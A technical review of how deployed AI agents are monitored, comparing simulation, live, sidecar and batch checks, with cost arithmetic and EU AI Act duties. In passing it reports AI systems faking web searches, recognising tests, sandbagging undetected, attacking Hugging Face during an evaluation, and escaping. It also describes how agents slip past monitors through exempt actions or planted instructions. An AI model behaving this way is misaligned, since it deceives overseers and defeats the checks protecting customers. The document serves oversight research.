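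The baseline was OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts for seven (54%).

Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. With the smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right for 20 of 27 rates (74%) and Challenging Prompts for 16. Deployment Simulation still did better, and errors about small changes do less harm, but a developer can expect accuracy closer to 74% than to 92%.

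OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how common each behaviour would be had a median error of about 1.5 times. If a behaviour occurred in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies for a behaviour whose real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

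A much simpler forecast is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but not significantly better overall (p = 0.66). Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of those. The method is therefore most useful for warning that a behaviour is about to become much more or less common.

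To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The model and the users' requests were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the test set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the software that generated the replies, which differed from the production version, and say they have since fixed the difference.

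The audit's best result was finding "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the chat traffic they studied, and the audit found it in a simulated release of GPT-5.1. But they ran the audit after the real release, and the behaviour was fairly common. They also underestimated its rate for GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21, so an audit can find a behaviour without accurately estimating how often it occurs.

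OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Testers still need to look for rarer dangers by trying to provoke them.

### Whether the model recognises the test

Models sometimes infer that they are in a test and behave differently. OpenAI measured how recognisable its simulation was by giving GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. Other monitors searched the tested model's reasoning for thoughts about how people were overseeing or scoring it.

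| Source of the conversation | GPT-5.2 called it an evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Conventional evaluations | 98.9 to 100% | 0.84 to 76% |

The conventional tests were easy to recognise from features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Replayed conversations contain few such cues because real users wrote them. The result covers one model, tested on conversations it had originally taken part in. A more capable model might notice small differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

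Synthetic customers probably reveal more to the agent about whether it is in a test. For example, if every simulated customer of the refund agent writes long, polite messages with the order number in the first line, that pattern is a good clue.

### Simulating tools for a coding agent

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and a replay needs a result for each one. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had a second model invent the results, using about 120,000 recorded runs by its own employees. This tool simulator had four aids:

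- the original run, so that it could give an identical call the same result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container where it could run commands
- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same run and had it pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Guessing would give 50%.

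The team had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might do better. A result can also look real but be wrong. Stronger evidence comes from a run with GPT-5.4 as the agent, in which misbehaviour rates were similar to those in the real runs.

The refund agent's tools are much simpler, so the shop could give the agent a test copy of the order database filled with invented customers. A simulated refund would then change the order's balance, and a second request for the same refund would fail as it should. The shop would not need a model to invent order records.

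### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Researchers outside an AI company rarely have access to its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the results with OpenAI's private figures.

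The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. Failure rates ranged from roughly one in 100,000 to one in ten, so the predictions are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but they are much less useful for choosing between two models. In the analysis by Williams and colleagues, comparisons based on WildChat identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

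Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the grader had no access to it, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because a grader often needs the reasoning to tell that the model was unsure.

The public data worked badly for agents. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little that resembles an agent's work. An outside evaluator of the refund agent would need recordings of customer service that include tool calls, and Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of such recordings.

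The researchers also compared replay with a synthetic method. GPT-5.4 judged replies from 15 models from four companies, and 11 of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the 11 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97. The researchers don't know whether this is because everyday conversations reveal something about serious risks or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary mistakes.

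### Nubank's screening before live tests

Nubank, a digital bank, uses synthetic customers to decide which versions of its support agents to test on real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Engineers state what a change should improve, simulate the current and new versions under the same conditions, and score both with the same model judges. A version that meets a preset standard can go on to a live test, in which some customers get the new version and others the old.

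The simulator is Snowglobe, a product of Guardrails AI, which employs two of the paper's authors. It plans a mix of requests and writing styles, creates a customer for each conversation, and keeps the invented tool results consistent across calls.

The test of the simulator compared four versions of a card-delivery agent that had already served real customers. The table shows the failure rate averaged over five criteria. The last column comes from a simpler simulator, in which one prompted model simulates the customer and another simulates the tools.

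| Version | Real customers | Snowglobe | Simpler simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% | 45.7% |

Snowglobe identified the best and worst versions and put five of the six pairs in the right order. The simpler simulator ranked the best version last. The correlation between Snowglobe's scores and the real ones was 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The individual rates were also unreliable, with an error of 12 percentage points for version 2.

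The simulated customers were easy to tell from real ones because they wrote much more, a median of 111 words per conversation compared with 19. Nubank's experts correctly identified 35 of 50 simulated conversations and 42 of 50 real ones.

The screen was still useful for finding large faults. It caught failed tool calls and one model set-up that lacked the software to read the model's tool calls. Engineers also used it to reject changes they had expected to help. In tests of a newer card-management agent, the first version transferred customers to staff unnecessarily in 22.4% of simulated sessions. Three of the four revisions did worse, and the fourth reduced the rate to 16%.

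Nubank then tested 29 combinations of models and settings in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The model it chose, Qwen3.5, failed a check on retrieving information in 35.2% of sessions, compared with 2.4% for the model already in use. The engineers reduced these failures by changing the instructions before any customer used the new version. In the live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

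An earlier live test compared the revised card-management agent with the old card-delivery agent. Completion without a person rose by 4.9 points, and the satisfaction score (the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors) rose by 36.7. Both results suggest the screen let good versions through. They don't show how many good versions it rejected, because Nubank did not test the rejected ones with customers.

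The simulation stops at the tool boundary, the point where the agent hands a call to the bank's systems. The agent chooses which tool to call and what inputs to send, and Snowglobe generates a simulated response. This protects customers' accounts and data, and it lets each conversation run without a shared copy of the bank's systems. Alcobaça and colleagues leave the tools to other kinds of testing, so their simulation does not cover how those systems behave, their delays, lasting changes to data or side effects. Read-only tools, such as a search of help articles, can stay live.

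### PRISM's daily tests

An agent that passed its tests before release can fail them later if the model behind it changes. *PRISM* (Chaitanya and Gundakaram, 2026) describes a system from Yellow.ai, which provides a platform for customer-service agents. A model turns the written requirements for an agent into test cases. Each test case has a fixed script for the customer, a prepared result for each tool and a list of conditions that the agent must meet, such as checking eligibility before asking why the customer wants to cancel. Another model judges the conversation.

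If a test fails, PRISM finds the part of the instructions responsible, rewrites only that part and runs the tests again. Once the agent passes and is deployed, PRISM reruns all the tests every day against the instructions in use. If a test that used to pass now fails, PRISM drafts a repair, and the operator decides whether to deploy it.

Over three weeks, it ran the daily tests 735 times across 35 agents. Seven runs, involving four agents, found a failure, and all seven failures were repaired within a day. The paper's figure of "99% production reliability" is the share of test runs without a failure. The study did not score real sessions, so the figure does not measure how often those went well.

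The paper attributes the seven failures to changes in the model's behaviour, but chance could also have caused them. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and the agents had an average of 52 tests each, so the daily runs included about 38,000 simulated conversations in which a few chance failures could occur. Running a failed test ten more times with the instructions unchanged would help to distinguish a lasting change from chance.

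Fixed scripts suit this purpose because the customer stays the same from one day to the next, but the prepared tool results stay the same too. If the shop's payment service renamed a field in its replies, every test would still pass while real refunds failed. Repeatedly correcting the agent's instructions until it passes the same tests can also produce an agent that is good mainly at those tests. The shop could set some tests aside and never use them to correct the instructions.

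### How many sessions to simulate

The refund agent takes a harmful action in 12 of its 10,000 daily sessions, or 0.12%. If a simulation reproduces this rate, the chance that n sessions contain no harmful one is (1 − 0.0012)^n. This falls to 5% at about 2,500 sessions, so a test of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one case. In general,

sessions needed for a 95% chance ≈ 3 / rate

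| Rate of the fault | Sessions needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.12% | 2,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

Sheahan and Carroll similarly report that their sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.003%.

The shop would have the time and money to run 2,500 sessions. Nubank's simulator produced 100 conversations in under ten minutes, so 25 such batches in a row would take about four hours. Jain and Sandhu found that one of the more faithful customer models cost about $0.0175 per session, or $44 for 2,500. Running the agent and the judge would cost extra.

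The calculation assumes that the simulation includes every cause of the harm. Suppose half of the harmful refunds happen when two members of a household share an account, but no simulated customers share one. The rate in simulation would be 0.06%, so the shop would need 5,000 sessions to have the same chance of finding a harmful refund, and no number of sessions would reveal the shared-account fault.

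The model judge also has to recognise the harmful sessions. About three of 2,500 sessions would be harmful, and a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would add about 25 false alarms.

Finding one case is much easier than measuring an improvement. If new instructions halved the rate from 0.12% to 0.06%, the shop would need about 39,000 simulated sessions with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it ran 2,500 sessions with the new instructions and found no cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.12%, the current rate.

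Simulating riskier tasks reduces the number of sessions needed. If all the harmful actions occurred in disputed refunds, and these made up 5% of sessions, the rate among disputes would be 2.4%. About 125 simulated disputes would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful action. To estimate the rate across all sessions, the shop would multiply the measured rate by 5%. Williams and colleagues suggest the same kind of weighted sampling for rare dangers but have not yet tried it.

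### What a simulation leaves out

Customers change what they do once they know how an agent behaves. If people find out that the refund agent rarely asks for photographs, some will claim refunds for kettles that still work. Recordings from before the release don't contain these requests, and a synthetic customer would make them only if somebody had thought to include them. Testing with the most recent conversations helps with gradual changes in what people ask for, but less with reactions to the new agent itself.

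The shop's systems and rules also change. A daily test like PRISM's can detect a change in the model, but a new returns policy needs new tests. Until someone writes them, the agent may pass the old tests by following the old policy.

Simulated sessions also tend to be short. Deployment Simulation regenerates only one reply, although OpenAI found no clear benefit from simulating more in early experiments. Nubank's simulated customers sent at most eight messages. A fault that builds up over hours may not appear in sessions this short. OpenAI's long-running model took unwanted actions that earlier evaluations had missed.

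Stand-in tools often behave better than real ones. In *SilentProbe*, many live services silently ignored bad requests. A stand-in built from the documentation would probably reject such requests, so the agent would never encounter the silent failure in testing. Separate simulated sessions also can't reproduce what happens when two customers try to return the same item at the same moment.

A simulation is harmless only if the test environment is properly isolated. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking part in an evaluation. The refund agent's test environment should therefore have no working payment credentials, and a monitor should watch it in the same way as the live service.

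An agent that recognises a test may also behave well only during the test. Good results in a recognisable test are therefore weak evidence about a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can underperform on purpose without being detected. The shop can apply the same checks before and after release and compare the results. If the agent skipped the identity check in 1% of real sessions but in none of 2,500 simulated ones, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The shop could then replay the real sessions up to the missed check. If the agent skipped it again, the simulated customers were probably too easy to handle. If the agent now made the check every time, the shop would have to look for differences between the test set-up and the live service, including anything that might let the agent recognise the test.

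## The four modes compared and combined

Simulation can expose a fault before it affects a customer, but only a monitor on the live service can stop a bad refund. The table compares the modes by what the monitor receives, when it decides and what it tends to miss.

| Mode | Monitor receives | Decides | Can still prevent | Added delay | Compute | Human work | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
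| Live | Proposed action, earlier steps | Before the action runs | That action | Milliseconds for rules, seconds for a model | One check per action | Handling blocked actions | Harm spread over several steps; routes that avoid the check |
| Sidecar | The run so far | During the run, a few actions late | Later actions in the run | Usually none | Repeated readings of a growing run | Handling paused sessions | Fast, irreversible actions; faults present since launch |
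| Batch | The whole run, other runs, later evidence | Minutes to a day after the run | Repeats of the same fault | None | One reading per run, often by a stronger model | Reading flagged runs, compensating customers | Runs outside the sample; subtle misbehaviour |
| Simulation | Invented or replayed runs | Before release | All harm from a fault, if the team fixes it first | None for customers | Thousands of runs per version | Writing tasks, checking the judge | Requests and tool faults that the simulation lacks; an agent that recognises the test |

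The calculations for the refund agent, which takes 12 harmful actions a day, come out as follows.

| Mode | Harmful cases | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live, every action | 10 of 12 stopped | 480 actions a day | About 11 seconds added per session |
| Live, refunds only | 10 of 12 stopped, if all are refunds | 24 actions a day | About 0.9 seconds added per refund |
| Sidecar | 6 of 12 stopped | 100 sessions a day | Verdict arrives four calls later |
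| Batch | 10 of 12 found, none stopped | 100 sessions a day | Verdict within 30 minutes of the session's end |
| Simulation | 95% chance of at least one case in 2,500 sessions | 25 sessions per test | Before release |

The live and batch rows use the 83% catch rate from Anthropic's tests on coding work, and the sidecar row assumes that the monitor prevents harm in half of the bad sessions. The table is therefore useful for comparing timing and false alarms, but it can't show which mode detects harm best.

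### Expected cost for three agents

A monitor is worth having if it saves more than it costs. The daily cost of an agent's mistakes and of monitoring it is

expected cost = N × (1 − r) × L + N × r × d × L + F × w + C

N is the number of harmful actions a day, r is the share the monitor catches, and L is the loss from one harmful action if nothing stops it. The first term is the harm from missed cases. The second is the harm done before detection, where d is the share of the loss that can no longer be recovered when somebody responds. In live mode, d is zero. F is the number of wrong interventions, w is the cost of each, and C covers compute and staff review.

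The formula gives very different results for three agents. The first agent drafts replies that a person approves before sending, the second is the refund agent, and the third edits production systems (the servers and databases a company runs on). All the figures are illustrative.

| | Drafting agent | Refund agent | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Actions a day | 120,000 | 120,000 | 10,000 |
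| Risky actions a day | 10,000 final drafts | 6,000 refunds | 500 irreversible changes |
| Harmful actions a day | 12 | 12 | 0.1 |
| Loss from each | $5 | $100 | $20,000 |
| Cost of a wrong interruption | $2 | $2 | $10 |
| Loss beyond recovery when a sidecar responds | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Loss beyond recovery after batch review | 100% | 70% | 90% |

Suppose every monitor catches 83% of harmful actions, all of which are among the risky ones. A live monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of the harmless actions it checks, and a sidecar wrongly interrupts 1% of sessions. Batch review wrongly flags 1% of sessions, and an investigating model clears nine in ten of these before staff spend $5 on each remaining case. A live check costs $0.0005. Reading a whole run, in sidecar or batch mode, costs $0.01 for a short session and $1 for one of the production agent's long runs. To the nearest $5, the daily costs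 are:

| Monitoring | Drafting agent | Refund agent | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Live, every action | $1,030 | $1,225 | $745 |
| Live, risky actions only | $95 | $255 | $360 |
| Sidecar | $310 | $900 | $725 |
| Batch | $260 | $1,100 | $1,885 |

For the drafting agent, no monitor pays for itself as long as the person who approves each draft reads carefully, because that person is already a live check. In Anthropic's August study, testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. If people caught bad drafts at the same rate, and each bad reply sent cost $100, the average loss per bad draft would rise from $5 to about $87. A live check on final drafts would then cut the daily cost from about $1,045 to $260.

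For the refund agent, checking every action costs slightly more than having no monitor, since the 480 wrong blocks cost $960. Checking only the refunds is by far the best option. In general, a live check on an action is worthwhile if

p × r × L > f × w + c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, f is the false positive rate and c is the cost of the check. For a refund, the left side is about 17 cents and the right side less than one cent. For the average action, both sides are about 0.8 cents.

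The production agent's mistakes are rare but very harmful, so checking every action live is worthwhile even if it wrongly blocks 40 actions a day. The sidecar does about as well. Checking only the irreversible changes looks better still, but that result depends on the assumption that all the harm comes from those changes. OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble through sequences of steps that could each pass a check on their own, so the real advantage of the selective check is probably smaller.

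These results depend heavily on whether refunds can be reversed. If the shop paid refunds as store credit that it could cancel the next day, it would lose nothing permanently before the batch review, and the cost of relying on batch review would fall from $1,100 to $405.

The production agent's speed matters most for the sidecar. If the agent worked so fast that 90% of the damage was beyond recovery by the time the sidecar stopped it, the sidecar's cost would rise to about $1,890, almost the same as for batch review.

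Higher volume makes live checks less attractive if the extra actions are harmless. With ten times as many refunds and the same 12 harmful ones, the refunds-only check would make 240 wrong blocks a day and cost $715. If harmful and harmless actions grow at the same rate, the ranking stays the same, but the shop may run out of staff to handle the alerts.

The formula leaves out what a company learns from its reviews. Batch review costs the shop $200 a day in compute and staff time. If it led to a fix that halved the harmful refunds, an otherwise unmonitored shop would save $600 a day from then on. The formula also treats one loss of $20,000 as equal to 200 losses of $100. A company that couldn't survive one bad change to its main database should spend more on preventing it than the average loss would justify.

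### A combined design

Since each mode covers some of the others' gaps, an operator can combine them in one cycle. The evidence for the individual steps varies.

1. **Simulate each new version before release.** The evidence is fairly good for large faults, because both Nubank and OpenAI compared simulated results with real traffic. It is weak for rare faults and for long runs.
2. **Run a new monitor in shadow operation.** PayPal does this with new rules. The reasoning is sound, but it is engineering judgement, as PayPal has published no comparison with enforcing the rules at once.
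3. **Hold only irreversible actions for a live check.** The arithmetic of false alarms supports this, and Anthropic has measured error rates for a similar arrangement. The choice of which actions to exempt is a judgement, and Ji and colleagues showed how badly it can go when an agent reaches the same result through an exempt action.
4. **Attach a sidecar to long runs.** Controlled tests at Meta and with LivePlan found benefits for coding agents, although the effect at Meta was small. OpenAI uses a sidecar against more serious misbehaviour but has published no catch rate.
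5. **Review every run in batch.** A model reads all the runs, and people read the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. OpenAI's September case shows that fast review can catch a real escape, but nobody outside the company knows how many it misses.
6. **Turn confirmed incidents into new tests.** OpenAI did this after its long-running model misbehaved. A test can show that the agent now handles the old case, but whether it also prevents similar failures is mostly a matter of judgement.

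There is less evidence for the cycle as a whole. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations monitor and audit machine-learning systems. Many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested it in realistic operation. The mechanisms they described rarely connected monitoring signals to a responsible person and to records for auditors. The two people who selected the studies often disagreed at first about which to include, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set.

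Mirto and colleagues propose a similar cycle for agents, with hostile test scenarios, runtime monitoring and records for auditors. They label these recommendations as their own interpretation, because counting papers on a topic can't show that a method works.

Marín and Chaudhary propose supplementing the usual permission check on each action with drift detection and a check on sequences of actions, such as five $4,800 transfers in a row to the same destination. They argue for the design by tracing attack scenarios through it and leave measurement to later work.

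### When two monitors miss the same cases

If either of two monitors can stop an action, a harmful one gets through only when both miss it. Suppose each monitor misses 17% of the refund agent's harmful actions. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%, of those actions. With 12 harmful actions a day, one gets past both monitors about every three days.

Now suppose that neither monitor receives the order record, and that 15% of the harmful actions are impossible to recognise without it. Each monitor also misses about 2.4% of the remaining cases, so its miss rate in testing is still 17%. But about 15% of harmful actions, or 1.8 a day, are now missed by both monitors, five times as many as before. Adding the second monitor therefore reduces the miss rate only from 17% to about 15%.

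What matters is how the second monitor does on the cases that the first one missed:

share missed by both = first monitor's miss rate × second monitor's miss rate on those misses

An operator can measure this by testing the second monitor on known misses from the first. Anthropic's August study allows the same calculation for people and a classifier. The testers stopped 13.6% of all dangerous commands, but only six (about 5%) of the 116 that the classifier allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

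Two monitors built on the same model are likely to make the same errors, such as accepting a false claim that a customer had given permission. Using models from different developers reduces this risk but does not remove it.

Shared context can cause the same problem even when the models are entirely different. In Ferrando's test, removing the label that tied an approval to its incident let an unsafe report through. A second monitor reading the same incomplete events would have had no better basis for a decision. A hostile instruction planted in the text might also mislead every model that reads it.

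A second monitor is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first. The shop could use a language model to judge the conversation, a fixed rule to compare the refund with the price, and the payment provider's nightly list to find refunds that neither checked. The shop also needs more than one person who can respond to alerts, because if they all go to the same busy employee, the agent may keep running even after two monitors detect a fault.

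Two monitors' misses are less likely to be independent when there is an attacker, who can keep trying until something passes both. A miss rate measured on ordinary mistakes is then a poor guide to how often attacks will get through.

False alarms also add up. If either monitor can block an action, and each wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions independently, together they wrongly block about 0.8%, or 960 a day for the refund agent. If the shop instead required both monitors to agree before blocking an action, wrong blocks would fall to about two a day, but the share of harmful actions that got through would rise from 2.9% to 31%. Letting either monitor block suits irreversible actions, where a miss can do serious harm, while requiring agreement suits cases where interruptions do more harm than misses.

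### What the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations also have legal duties to keep records and supervise their systems. The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems. These are either systems used for certain purposes, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit (Annex III), or regulated products, such as medical devices, and their safety components (Annex I). The shop's refund agent would probably fall outside both groups.

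The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, and the dates that matter most for monitoring are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on post-market monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to the uses in Annex III |
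| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to the products in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent whose model, tools and instructions change every few months may soon lose this exemption.

The amendment did not change the basic duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. The consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still requires them to follow the system's instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also monitor the system's operation, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents.

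According to VDE, a German technology association, a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must stop using it and inform the provider, the distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, the deployer must notify the provider first.

According to *Article 26*, a page from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the logging duty covers only logs that the system generates automatically and that the deployer controls, and other laws can set a different period for keeping them. A bank that rents an agent may therefore hold only part of the record. The deployer of a high-risk agent would also have to establish which parts of its traces count as logs before deleting message content early. The page also includes an exception for financial institutions, which meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

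An organisation must also be able to prove that its oversight works. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, argues that this requires a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened, and that an organisation chart is not enough. Many companies have a retention policy but can't show that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

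The provider is responsible for post-market monitoring. A provider is the organisation that develops a system and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name, so a company that builds a high-risk agent for itself can be both provider and deployer. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The European Union dropped a provision for a binding template, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary one. Providers will have more freedom to fit the plan to their organisation, but regulators may find the plans harder to compare.

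None of these deployer duties requires a verdict before every action. Batch review could supply many of the records, but the overseer also needs a way to stop the system quickly.

### What NIST found missing

The United States has no equivalent duties in the report that Rao and colleagues wrote for NIST. It documents the obstacles to monitoring deployed AI, based on three workshops and 87 papers. Besides functionality and operational monitoring, it lists four other kinds. For the refund agent, they might ask:

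- human factors: do customers understand the agent's replies?
- security: can an attacker obtain money or data?
- compliance: does the agent follow consumer law and the shop's policy?
- large-scale impacts: does it refuse some groups of customers more often than others?

The four modes can supply data for all of these, but most studies of agent monitors concern functionality and security. A monitor that finds every wrong payment may not detect that customers find the agent confusing. Asking customers doesn't fully solve this. Workshop participants warned that the people who answer automatic surveys are mostly unhappy.

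Participants also lacked agreed standards, reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and enough people to keep up with fast rollouts. Logs were scattered across systems. Some participants didn't know what their organisation would do with an alert, the same weakness that delayed OpenAI's response in July 2026. The shop is in a relatively good position because it can use its order and payment records to settle many cases.

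The report leaves open who should monitor a system and how often. For the shop, the expected-cost formula can help in choosing how often to check, because the best interval depends on how much harm accumulates between checks. The formula can't determine who is responsible when different companies supply the model, the agent and the tools. The literature search ended in June 2025, so the report omits much of the later work on agents.

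### The argument over monitoring at scale

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that regulators and safety experts are relying on infrastructure that isn't yet mature. Their example is a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. They argue that recording every model call, tool call and reasoning step would be too expensive, and that other companies would hold much of the data and not share it. Automated monitors would add computing costs, and people would still have to judge the alerts. Those people would need knowledge of banking, as well as skill at sorting alerts, to tell a defensible decision about a client from a discriminatory one. They report that even in cybersecurity, which has had decades to build such systems, 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

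No developer appears to have replied to the article directly, but the systems developers have built are a partial answer. OpenAI monitors almost all of its standard internal coding traffic, and Anthropic now screens its models' outputs with little extra computing power. Large companies can evidently afford to record and score a great deal of activity.

These companies control the model, the orchestration layer and the logs, while the bank in the example may control none of them. Their published figures also measure coverage and cost, so they give little indication of how much harm the monitors miss. Google DeepMind seems to accept part of the argument. In a roadmap that Srikumar and Nguyen quote, the company expects to need "increasingly costly measures" to contain and oversee its own internal agents.

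The claim is too strong for a simple agent inside one company. The shop, for example, could afford to store and review all of its refund agent's traces. The argument is much more convincing for agents that run for days or pass work between companies, where no single organisation has the complete trace.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk of each deployment. The expected-cost results support this, since the drafting agent hardly needs a monitor and the production agent clearly does. They also want a shared trace format with privacy rules built in from the start. Such a format would help most where several companies handle one request.

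They also point to sampling in network security, where a system may log one packet in a thousand. At that rate, the shop would hardly ever record a harmful session.
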